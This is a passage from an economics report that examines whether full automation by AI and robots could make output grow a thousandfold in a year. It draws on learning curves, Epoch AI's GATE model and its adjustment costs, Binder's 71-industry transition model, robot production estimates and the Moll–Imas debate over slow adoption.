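| Energy and farming | 2–10 | 3–15 | 130–40 billion times |

A 20% saving with each doubling halves the cost after 3.1 doublings, so the constructed example nearly matches the figure for the whole economy. This match isn't new evidence, because that figure and the returns to research come from the same study by Bloom and colleagues. A 20% fall in cost is equivalent to the 25% gain from doubling research effort. The learning curve differs only in that the gain arrives sooner, as soon as the stock doubles.

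The Bloom figures also measure research spending rather than the number of machines. Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does, which they think is roughly reasonable because more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment. The difference between the two measures probably explains a dispute in the essay's comments, where a reader doubted the figure of 0.2 for chips. The reader cited cost falls of 20–30% for each doubling of the number produced, which means two to three doublings to halve the cost. Both figures could be right if the number of chips grew much faster than research spending. In the simple model, however, the choice between them determines whether thousandfold annual growth takes four months or several years.

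Historical data also make it hard to tell learning from the passage of time. Suppose an industry doubles its stock of machines every three years and its costs fall by 20% with each doubling, which is about 7% a year. The producers may have learned by making more machines, or they may have benefited from advances elsewhere that would have come anyway, and the data fit both explanations equally well.

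The two explanations predict different results for an automated economy. Eleven doublings in under five years would cut costs by 91% if costs fall with each doubling, but by only 30% if they fall with time. In the second case, the growth rate would take about 33 years to reach 6.9.

Robot costs might fall faster. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that they recently fell by 40% in a year, compared with an earlier forecast of 15–20% a year. If the price of all machines fell by 40% every year, regardless of how many the economy made, the growth rate would reach 6.9 per year in 4.8 years. At 15–20% a year, it would take 11 to 15 years.

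### Better designers, cost floors and dearer inputs

Another reader of Forethought's essay argued that the estimates are too cautious, because superintelligent engineers would learn faster than people and need fewer doublings to halve the cost. Davidson replied that this would bring a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, the economy would reach a given speed with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and then continue along the same curve.

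In the simple model, even a one-time tenfold increase in how much the economy learns from each new machine cuts the time to thousandfold annual growth from 4.7 years to about 2.3. The economy gets there with roughly 200 times as many machines, instead of 2,000 times as many.

The reader doubted that the slope would stay the same, and asked Davidson to imagine ten-year-olds building robots with their parents' money. Davidson thought the children would get stuck early, at a high price or with no working robot. For AI to stay on a steeper curve, its advantage over people in learning from each robot would have to keep growing, from tenfold to more than a thousandfold. The reader answered that the advantage does grow this way whenever people reach a plateau and cleverer designers don't. For example, modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier builders might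 have needed a thousand failures.

By the end of the exchange, Davidson accepted that superintelligence might find better ways to organise research, as people did with the scientific method, and that the gains might arrive gradually enough to look like a steeper curve. Neither side had data on how AI engineers learn. Both agreed that progress can stall, and Davidson expected experience curves to flatten near a technology's limits until research produced a new technology.

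Thousandfold annual growth could be impossible if part of a machine's price can never fall. If 5% of the original price is fixed, the growth rate still reaches 6.9 after 5.6 years, but the economy then has 24,000 times as many machines as at the start, instead of 2,000 times as many. If 10% is fixed, the growth rate can never exceed 6.0, and output multiplies by at most about 400 in a year.

Some costs could rise instead. A reader of Forethought's essay objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as demand did. A reader of *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* expected new kinds of robots to cause temporary shortages of things nobody had thought scarce.

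Suppose materials make up 10% of a machine's price at first and become 10% more expensive with each doubling, while the other 90% follows the learning curve. After nine or ten doublings, the rising cost of materials outweighs further savings elsewhere. The growth rate peaks at 1.7 per year and then falls. An economy might avoid this by finding substitutes, but on this path it would have only a few years to find them.

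### Hammond's criticism of the AK model

Samuel Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in November 2023, objects to the AK model behind calculations like these. The model assumes that α, the exponent on capital, is exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Hammond regards forecasts of explosive growth as a trivial consequence of it.

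The condition matters less over a few years than over centuries. With an α of 0.95 and no learning curve, growth that starts at 0.6 per year is still 0.42 per year after capital has grown a thousandfold. With the learning curve, an α of 0.9 only delays thousandfold annual growth from 4.7 years to 6.9. Growth keeps speeding up as long as α is above 0.68, the threshold Erdil and Besiroglu derive from the returns to research.

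Hammond has a stronger objection to that threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu hold the returns to research constant at 0.32, but Hammond expects them to drift towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. The simple model is very sensitive to such a decline. If the first doubling saves 20%, the next 18% and the next 16.2%, with each saving a tenth smaller than the last, the growth rate can never exceed 5.0. The decline would be hard to notice at first, because the first few doublings would look almost the same as under a constant 20%.

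He also doubts that the returns seen in one industry would hold for the whole economy. A pizzeria that sells more pizza can invest in making it more cheaply, but at some point people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers. Hamburgers have their own learning curve, and knowing how to make better pizza may not help. An economy that mainly builds machines for other machines would take longer to run out of demand, because its own factories buy the machines. But it needs many kinds of machines, and new kinds would start without the savings that experience had brought to older ones.

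Hammond's remaining objection is that if the owners of capital spent their entire income on more capital, production would outstrip consumption, profits would collapse and the economy would fill with unused capital, like China's ghost cities. This is a good objection to reinvesting everything indefinitely, but no household that followed the Ramsey rule would do that. The objection is weaker against very high investment. With a θ of 1, a household in an economy growing a thousandfold a year consumes only about 1% of output, but its consumption also rises a thousandfold during the year. Investment on that scale makes sense if people eventually want what the machines can make.

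## What changes when investment is costly and planned ahead?

In the simple investment model, each machine costs the same no matter how many the buyer orders, and the owners reinvest a fixed share of output without looking ahead. In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, fast expansion costs extra, and a planner who foresees the whole path of automation decides how much to invest each year.

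### How GATE works

*GATE* (2025), the paper that introduces the model, starts with spending on chips and research. Chips add computing power, while research makes new chips cheaper and AI software more efficient. Computing power multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute. The planner uses some of it to train AI systems and the rest to run them. More training lets the systems do more kinds of task. The number of "digital workers" doing a task is the effective compute used to run it divided by the amount needed to match one human worker. Digital workers raise output, which the planner divides between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research.

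The production function is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is ordinary capital, meaning everything except computers. F is an input that never grows, such as land, but its exponent μ is zero by default, so it drops out. T combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks:

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here Tᵢ is the amount of work on task i. The default ρ of −0.65 means extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Once AI can do every task, digital workers can multiply along with machines, and the model comes close to the AK model.

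GATE holds general productivity, A, constant. Research in the model improves only chips and AI software, not methods of smelting aluminium or building factories. Epoch left out general productivity growth partly because it would often lead to hyperbolic growth, and a planner has trouble comparing plans that all end in unlimited consumption.

The table lists the main default settings from Epoch AI's documentation of the model. An operation is a single calculation by a chip.

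| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion a year |
| Ordinary capital at the start | $450 trillion, of which 6.5% wears out each year |
| Exponent on capital (α) | 0.35 |
| Human workers | 3.6 billion |
| Yearly operations from $1 of chips | 10¹⁸ at the start, 10²³ at most |
| Chips that wear out | 30% a year |
| Software efficiency | 1 at the start, 10,000 at most |
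| Largest training run at the start | 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Training needed before AI can do every task | 10^36.5 effective operations |
| Planner's impatience (ρ in the Ramsey rule) | 5% a year |
| Loss of value from extra consumption (θ) | 1.45 |

AI does about 10% of tasks until training reaches roughly 10^30.6 effective operations. Each further tenfold increase in training adds about 15 percentage points to that share. Letting an AI system think for longer can substitute for some training, up to the equivalent of a training run about 300 times as large.

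The exponent on research spending is 0.14, so spending 1,000 times as much speeds up progress by only a factor of 2.6. The sources disagree about how quickly further progress gets harder. The documentation gives returns to research of 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, while the exponents in the *GATE* paper imply returns of 1.8 and 0.44. Software is therefore above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress in the documentation but below it in the paper. According to the documentation, these returns are among the settings that matter most.

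### The price of hurrying

An adjustment cost is the extra cost of expanding a capital stock quickly. Suppliers have to pay for overtime, bid against each other for scarce equipment and train new people in a rush. In GATE, the yearly spending on chips is

spending = V × ((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ × a)

V is what the existing chips would cost with no extra charge for speed. The rate x is the amount of new chips per year as a multiple of the existing stock. The timescale a is two years by default, and the exponent χ (chi) is 4.

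Suppose the stock of computing power has to grow a thousandfold in a year and chips don't improve. The continuous growth rate is 6.9, and replacing worn-out chips adds 0.3, so x is 7.2. Then a × x + 1 is 15.4. Raising that to the fourth power gives about 56,500, and dividing by 8 gives about 7,060. The planner therefore has to spend 7,060 times the value of the existing stock per year to add 7.2 times the stock per year, so each new chip costs about 980 times its ordinary price. If the existing chips were worth $1 trillion, spending would start at 64 times world output.

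Ordinary capital follows a gentler formula:

spending = K × (x + a × x² / 2)

This calculation uses the chip formula with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year. For the economy to grow a thousandfold in a year, investment (x) must be 6.97 times the capital stock per year, including 6.5% of the stock to replace wear. The extra cost of investing that quickly adds another 24.3, so total spending is about 31 times the capital stock per year, and each unit costs 4.5 times its ordinary price.

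The next table, calculated here from the two formulas, shows how the extra cost rises with speed.

| Growth in one year | Chips cost (multiple of ordinary price) | Ordinary capital costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Doubling | 10 | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | 71 | 2.2 |
| Thousandfold | 980 | 4.5 |

By the formula, owners who invest an amount equal to their whole capital stock in one year lose about 27% of the money to adjustment costs, and the other 73% becomes capital. Epoch's documentation overstates the loss, putting it at about 70%.

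The exact multiple for chips means little because it depends heavily on settings that Epoch had to guess. The model's users can choose an exponent from 3 to 5 and a timescale from one to four years. Across that range, a chip during thousandfold growth costs from 26 to about 164,000 times its ordinary price.

Expanding faster costs more, which gives the planner a strong reason to start early. Turning $1 million worth of chips into $1 billion worth in one year would cost about $1 trillion, but doing it over ten years would cost only about $14 billion. An owner who waited until AI was profitable would pay far more than one who expected this and started early.

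Better software avoids the charge for speed because it improves chips that are already running. If software became ten times as efficient during the year, the number of chips would have to grow only a hundredfold, and each would cost about 350 times the ordinary price. Better chip designs help less directly: they lower the ordinary price of computing power, but the charge depends on how fast total computing power grows, whether from more chips or better ones.

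### Could GATE's economy grow a thousandfold in a year?

In GATE, a dollar of chips can eventually do 100,000 times as many operations as in 2025, and software can become 10,000 times as efficient. At both limits, the chips for one digital worker would cost a tenth of a cent, even for the hardest tasks. Even with adjustment costs at a multiple of 980, making the number of such workers grow a thousandfold in a year would cost about $7 a year per worker.

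Ordinary capital is a bigger obstacle. At the start, each dollar of it produces about 24 cents of output a year. For the economy to grow a thousandfold in a year, each dollar would have to produce $31, even if the planner consumed nothing and put everything into ordinary capital. General productivity can't rise, so the only way to get more out of each machine is to assign more workers to it. Under the production function, this would take about 1,700 times as many workers per dollar of capital as today, or one worker for every $72 of buildings and equipment instead of one for every $125,000.

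The formulas allow this because a Cobb-Douglas function lets extra labour make up for missing machines without limit, and because the model's digital workers need no bodies. In practice, digital workers would often need robots. Each of Binder's robots costs $30,000, about 400 times as much as the $72 of equipment it would tend. The launch post for the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), lists the omission of robots among the reasons some of the model's predictions are unrealistic.

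The online version of GATE couldn't show such growth properly anyway, because it calculates in one-year steps. The planner would have to add 999 times the opening stock in a single step, instead of building on chips and machines added in previous weeks. If the program applies the formulas to that opening stock, chips cost about two billion times their ordinary price and ordinary capital about 500 times. Epoch reports that step length makes little difference as long as the steps are short enough. A year is short enough for an economy growing at 10%, but too long for one that would double ten times in that time.

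### What the planner chooses

Growth in Epoch's published results is much slower than a thousandfold a year, though still far above anything in economic history. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 with default settings. Growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of all tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. The launch post gives a range of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% growth during automation, or about 6–60% a year. At 60%, a thousandfold increase would take almost 15 years.

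Growth above 20% at such an early stage surprised Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model. It is partly explained by the large one-time gain from partial automation. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on 30% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 70%. With the same machines, output is about 80% higher than when people do everything. Spread over three years, that is growth of more than 20% a year. To keep growing at that pace, the economy has to keep automating more tasks or adding machines quickly.

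In the best plan for 2025, the planner also invests $25 trillion in AI, or about 24% of world output, even though AI produces very little at that time. The planner invests this much because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and automation would let AI produce much of that value. Waiting would delay the gain and raise the cost of catching up.

Nobody invested anything close to that in 2025. Epoch estimates that the major AI companies invested about $200 billion in 2024. The growth figure for 2027 therefore depends on two years of investment that never happened, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. Benzell also tried the most pessimistic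 settings that the model's online version allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030, so the model isn't much help in judging whether fast growth is likely.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap between planned and actual investment, including fear of regulation or high taxes, and the unknown cost of automating physical work. They also think investors may see something important that the model leaves out. Even so, they count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This inference seems weak, because the model's first prediction is wrong by a factor of more than 100, and a fault in the model is at least as likely to explain that as a mistake by nearly every investor.

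### Doubtful investors, stuck workers and shared research

Epoch added three optional features to make the results less extreme. When Potlogea and Ho switched on all three, the simulated economy grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies in their best years. Growth still exceeded 30% a year around full automation.

The first add-on makes investors unsure how far automation can go. In this run, they initially see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do all of them. They invest less until AI passes 30%, which removes the uncertainty. The 12% is measured later, when AI can do 40% of tasks, so it describes an economy recovering from that earlier caution. The model always follows the most optimistic possibility that investors consider, so their doubts always turn out to be wrong. A user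 can set a lower ceiling, but then full automation never arrives.

The second add-on stops people from changing jobs. By default, a driver whose work AI takes over moves immediately, and at no cost, to a task that still needs people. With the add-on, the driver never works again. In the example where AI takes over 30% of tasks, the gain in output falls from about 80% to about 43%, because the remaining tasks get no extra workers. Real economies lie between these two cases, and the add-on makes no difference once there are no human tasks left.

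The third add-on covers research whose benefits spread to other companies. A laboratory that finds a better training method can't keep all the profit, so it has less reason to look for one. In the run with all three add-ons, the planner treats research spending as if it were a tenth of its real size. With an exponent of 0.14, dividing the spending by ten cuts the speed of progress by only 28%. That may help explain why Potlogea and Ho found that this add-on barely changed investment in 2025. Adding the investors' doubts reduced that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 gives a figure of more than a fifth even under uncertainty, presumably with different settings.

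The add-ons slow the approach to full automation, by delaying investment or making human work scarcer, but they don't affect what an economy can do once machines perform every task. It is therefore unsurprising that growth near full automation is still rapid when they are included, and this result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

### One planner and no rules

Epoch AI thanked Ben Golub, an economist, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for extensive reviews of the model.

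One economic objection is that the model holds ρ fixed while AI changes. A system that handles routine work can make an experienced lawyer more productive, but a better system may later do the lawyer's job. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that the relationship between human and AI work will probably be more complex than one constant can describe. That complexity could considerably change the path to full automation, though it matters less afterwards.

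Another objection is that GATE assumes a single planner runs the world economy. It has no competing firms, wages or interest rates, and no regulation that could keep people in jobs AI can do. Benzell and Fradkin point out that rival laboratories may waste money by training similar systems, while companies that capture only part of the benefit may invest too little. Fradkin guesses that the second problem is larger. If so, GATE's planner invests more than real companies would.

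Automation would also change who has money to invest, because the owners of capital would receive nearly all income after full automation. Investment would rise if they save more than workers do, and fall if they spend their income quickly. A model with a single representative household can't capture this. Benzell wanted users to be able to set the saving rate, because governments can change it by running larger or smaller deficits. He also asked for controls for licensing rules and safety checks.

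AI researchers tend to complain that GATE is too cautious. Greenblatt found the most aggressive preset on its website much slower than his own middle estimate. He couldn't tell how the model handles AI systems that become better researchers as they grow, or that build chip factories faster than people can. He concluded that its assumptions in effect ignore superhuman performance. Benzell and Fradkin also think the model leaves out some gains. AI could run a warehouse's heating more efficiently without replacing any worker, but GATE doesn't include such savings because general productivity never rises in the model.

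Epoch warns in its documentation that GATE probably predicts poorly close to and after full automation, the period that matters most for thousandfold growth. In the model, more training is useful mainly because it lets AI do more human tasks. Once AI can do all of them, the planner stops training, although better systems might do valuable things that no human can. The finding that explosive growth still occurs with all three add-ons comes from this period. Before then, at 40% automation, the same run gives 12% growth.

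Epoch AI says the program sometimes fails to find the best plan, especially with extreme settings. It advises against treating the outputs as forecasts and considers the model more useful for showing how investment, automation and growth affect each other.

### When machines build the factories

The adjustment cost estimates are based on economies in which people built everything. For ordinary capital, Epoch relied partly on British data from 1970 to 2000, which suggested a timescale of one to three years. Another study it cites found timescales from 0.1 to 10 years. For chips, Epoch used records of 635 factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which took about 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Epoch chose the exponent of 4 because it judged chip supply chains to be especially hard to expand. None of these data include an industry growing close to a thousandfold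 in a year, so the calculated costs depend more on the shape of the cost curve than on any measured expansion.

The default cost curve for chips already looks too steep at present speeds. Nvidia's total computing capacity has recently doubled every ten months. At that rate, the formula makes chips cost 12 times the ordinary price, which Epoch took from the market price of an Nvidia chip, so buyers should have been paying about 12 times what they did. The model partly compensates by starting with a small stock of AI chips, worth about $10 billion at the ordinary price, but this doesn't make the cost curve more reliable.

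Automation would probably shorten the timescale, because robots could build factories faster and one trained AI technician could be copied a million times. If the chip timescale fell from two years to three months, a chip during thousandfold growth would cost about 8 times the ordinary price instead of 980 times. If it fell only to one year, the chip would still cost about 160 times the ordinary price. Whether machines can build chip factories in months therefore matters far more than how the planner uses the budget.

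Some of the delay would remain even without human workers, because chips would still take weeks to process, and the machines that make them need parts from other specialised machines that must be built first. A cost formula represents this delay badly because it lets the planner get any number of chips immediately by paying enough. In a real factory, a chip that takes weeks to make can't be ready today unless production started weeks ago, however much the planner pays.

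At this one speed, the two approaches happen to agree quite well. A one-year production lag multiplies the capital productivity needed for thousandfold growth by 1,000, which is almost the same as the extra cost of chips, 980. The factor of 4.5 for ordinary capital corresponds to a lag of about two and a half months. Applying the full lag and the full adjustment cost to the same factory would probably count part of the delay twice.

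Because machines would not yet have built their own factories, the first expansion after full automation would also depend on ports, power lines and chip plants designed for human workers, and on suppliers used to growing by a few per cent a year. The old cost curve might describe what those first orders cost fairly well, even if it became useless a few doublings later.

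## Could growth jump in the first year after full automation?

On the first day of full automation, the economy would still consist of factories, shops and power stations built for human purposes. The self-reproduction rate is an economy's growth rate once it has the best mix of industries, and leaves out the time needed to reach that mix. Trammell and Korinek also focus on long-run effects rather than the transition.

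The United States makes far less machinery than Binder's fastest-growing mix needs, and hospitals and restaurants can't make up the difference by producing lathes.

### Starting from a small automated sector

A simple example of the transition from Binder has a small automated sector growing inside an otherwise unchanged economy. Investors send it a fixed share of GDP each year as machines and materials, and the sector reinvests everything it produces. Its capital therefore grows from both sources:

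growth of K per year = g × K + i × Y

K is the sector's capital, g is its self-reproduction rate, Y is the output of the old economy and i is the share of that output that investors send. If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (i × Y / g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

Total output doubles when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. Suppose this requires capital worth three years of output, and that g is 0.6. If the sector receives 13% of GDP, the share that now goes into structures, equipment and housing, the doubling takes about four and a half years. If it receives only 0.1%, the doubling takes about twelve and a half. A contribution 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only eight years, because the sector soon grows mainly from its own output.

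The table, calculated here from the same formula, shows how much the whole economy grows in each year.

| Year | Growth if the sector receives 13% of GDP | Growth if it receives 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 38% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |
| Long run | 82% | 82% |

The economy grows by at most 6% in the first year, even though the automated sector's capital could grow by 82% a year. If the sector's contribution is at the low end, the effect might not be noticeable in national statistics for five years or more.

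### Moving 71 industries at once

The example assumes that investors can turn any part of GDP into machines. Binder's fuller model drops this assumption and covers 71 American industries, each limited by the capital it already has. A hypothetical planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. Each industry's output must first cover the materials other industries use, the replacement of worn-out capital, and household consumption, and the rest can go to expansion. Household consumption stays at today's level throughout the transition.

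Over a long enough period, the planner's goal hardly matters, even though making more shoes takes different factories from making more electricity. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway. A driver on a long journey will go out of the way to reach the motorway, stay on it for most of the distance and leave it only near the destination. Similarly, the best plan first moves the economy to its fastest-growing mix, keeps it close to that mix and switches to shoes or electricity near the end.

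Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, since they are already large and need a lot of capital. Every other industry needs energy, so utility output is probably the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years utility output takes to grow, before allowing for construction delays.

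| Energy output compared with today | Free labour, plants run as now | Robots and computing at central cost, plants run as now | The same costs, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With plants running around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its long-run doubling time of about a year. If it continued at that pace, energy output would reach 1,000 times today's level after almost 12 years, compared with about 10 for an economy that had the right mix from the start. The wrong starting mix adds only about two years, but the delay comes at the beginning, which rules out a jump in the first year.

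Construction delays and consumption slow the first doubling further. The next table shows how many years it takes when plants run around the clock.

| Largest share of output that owners can reinvest | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Reinvesting more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. The most plausible combinations of delay and reinvestment give a first doubling in four to five years. With a six-month delay and half of output reinvested, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

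Dismantling existing capital would not help much. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it housing, shops, offices and hospitals. If the planner in the model can tear these down and reuse the parts, the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically large share of the parts is usable. People still need most of the buildings, and a demolished house contains little that a machine-tool factory could use. Asking people to postpone buying cars and other durable goods makes almost no difference.

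These estimates could be too low, because the planner coordinates everything perfectly and starts with working robots and AI systems. They could also be too high, because the economy would probably have shifted towards machinery before full automation.

Chips are a particular worry because the larger chip industry that Binder expects to compensate for long waits won't exist yet on the first day of automation. A table of only 71 industries could also easily miss a shortage of chip factories. Still, Binder's results for the transition make him doubt that chips would be the bottleneck.

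### How many robots could factories make?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine the supply of robots at the start of the transition. They ask how much manufacturers could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and buyers would pay for as many as they could get. In this scenario, human engineers and workers do all the building. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after factories have produced a large number of capable ones.

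| Robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable per year by the end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The recent doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide, because production started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Robotic arms, a much older product, have recently taken about eight years to double.

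Past surges in demand give a better idea of what factories can do. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in synthetic rubber production from almost nothing to 4.65-fold. Production of artillery shells in America and Europe grew 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the cases most like robotics, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge would make production of four-legged robots double every 5–8 months, and of established types such as arms and drones every 10–16 months. Even at the pace of wartime rubber, the fastest in the comparison, a thousandfold increase would take four and a half years.

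Denain and Rivière also find that most robot parts wouldn't run out, since manufacturers already make billions of cameras and bearings a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If robot makers bought the world's entire output, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 figure. Under intense demand, reducer production could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands would need many more reducers each.

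Building factories causes an earlier delay. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries, although American carmakers have converted existing plants in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. In the scenario, manufacturers spend much of the first year building capacity, so humanoid production can't rise far above its previous trend until that capacity is ready.

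Ten million humanoids would be more than 600 times the number made in 2025. But if each replaced four full-time workers, as Binder assumes, a year's production would do the work of 40 million people, or about 1% of the world's workforce. So an industry that starts near zero can grow several hundredfold in five years while the economy around it hardly changes. Binder's model of the transition is broadly consistent with these figures. With plants running around the clock, it reaches 20 million robots in about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

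### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas think growth will probably be much slower than this, and that rates above 10% a year are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's abilities to keep rising explosively, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce an economic explosion once machines replace labour. But they argue that five conditions must all hold for double-digit growth to happen in practice. The table compares these conditions with the assumptions in Binder's calculation.

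| Condition for double-digit growth | What Binder's calculation assumes |
|---|---|
| Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy | Machines can do every job from the first day |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines produce | Growth means physical output, whatever people spend on services |
| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | A planner invests whatever consumption leaves over |
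| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value | No such losses occur |
| Automated research makes technology advance explosively | Technology doesn't improve at all |

The last row suggests that Moll and Imas require too much. If physical production were fully automated and owners invested heavily, energy output could double in four to five years with existing technology, an average growth rate of 15–19% a year. But Binder assumes rapid automation of the whole economy, which seems to be the hardest condition to meet soon.

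Moll has also bet money on slow growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person, after inflation, rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Growth is measured from the peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner, so MacAskill's side should expect to make money if its chance of winning is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is below. Growth of 15% would be extraordinary for the United States, but growing a thousandfold in a year requires a continuously compounded rate almost 50 times as high.

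The history of electricity gives some support to the expectation of slow adoption. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong writes that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around electric motors, because the full benefit came only after owners changed the layout of buildings designed for a central steam engine. He expects AI's effects to arrive similarly, through many small and uneven improvements.

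Evidence on how quickly AI is being adopted is mixed. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites figures showing that most companies using AI were still experimenting with it or running pilots, and only about a third had begun to use it on a larger scale. But a speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and has met few of the expected obstacles. Both could be true, because people can start using a chatbot long before their employer reorganises work around it.

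### Does slow adoption only cause a delay?

Binder had answered the general objection about adoption a month before Moll and Imas published their essay, arguing that slow adoption would at worst postpone an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a delay of a few years is small compared with that uncertainty. The example with 0.1% of GDP supports his view, because a few determined investors could start an automated sector while every other company carried on as before. New factories wouldn't need the rebuilding that held back electrification.

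The argument works for a one-time delay. If companies need three years to accept robots and then expand normally, output follows the same path three years later, and its eventual growth rate is unchanged. But a delay that recurs with every new generation of machines acts like a longer production lag. By the lag equation, a recurring one-year delay would cut a growth rate of 0.79 per year to 0.49, and a rate of 6.9 to 1.5. In the second case, the economy would grow about 4.5-fold in a year instead of a thousandfold. Safety tests or permits for each new design could cause such a delay, even in a country that had fully accepted robots.

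Much of the disagreement is about when automation will happen and how far it will spread. Moll and Imas make a claim about the next 10 to 15 years, while Binder makes one about the period after full automation and doesn't say when that will come. If full automation arrived in 2045, both could be right. Growth in the forecasts of Korinek and colleagues depends heavily on the timing and extent of automation. It reaches 15% in their extreme scenario, but in the modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point by 2030.

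They also differ over what AI workers would be like. Binder expects them to resemble an influx of skilled labourers who can start work wherever they are needed. Moll and Imas deny that AI is like adding a million workers to the economy. If firms have to redesign their procedures before AI systems are useful, growth will be slower than you would expect from the number of virtual workers.

The economic dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the date. Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards things machines can't fully produce, and they doubt that firms will find enough buyers to justify the investment. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand for goods wouldn't run out quickly. That increase covers the first three or four of the ten doublings needed for thousandfold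 growth. Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks the main disagreement is about production bottlenecks, which many economists see as a serious limit on growth and AI researchers tend to discount.

### What would a first-year jump need?

Automation could cause some growth immediately, before anyone built new factories. Erdil and Besiroglu list a burst of automation as a separate source of rapid growth, because output rises as machines quickly take over many tasks. But this is a one-time gain, and existing equipment limits its size. By Binder's figures, running today's plants every hour of the week would roughly double their output. Forethought expects a much larger, tenfold gain from AI-directed workers, but that would take a few years.

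Output could in principle grow a thousandfold in the first year if owners built most of the automated capital beforehand and left it idle until AI could run it. With existing methods, the capital would multiply only about 1.8-fold during the year, so the idle factories would have to be able to produce about 550 times the economy's current output on the first day. Hardly any investor would pay for that, and most of the expansion would have taken place in earlier years. If energy use rose in proportion to output, running the factories would also take more power than solar panels on all the world's land could supply.

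The alternative is capital that copies itself extremely fast. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how fast an automated sector would have to double for total output to grow a thousandfold within a year. It assumes that the sector grows only from its own output and has no production lag.

| Automated sector's share of output at the start | Doublings needed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
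| The whole economy | 10 | 37 days |
| 1% | 17 | 22 days |
| One millionth | 30 | 12 days |
| One billionth | 40 | 9 days |

One billionth of US output is about $29,000 a year, less than the pay of a typical full-time worker. A replicator that started at that size and doubled every nine days could overtake the economy within the year. Outside investment would make this somewhat easier. If investors could turn 13% of GDP into replicators from the first day, doubling every 28 days would be enough.

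In theory, the fastest of Binder's solar power systems also doubles in nine days, but that figure covers only the power supply. The replicators would have to make their own chips, motors and bearings just as quickly. If they had to buy even one essential part from ordinary factories, they could expand only as fast as those factories increased production, and new factories take at least six months to build.

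## Can a few slow inputs hold back the whole economy?

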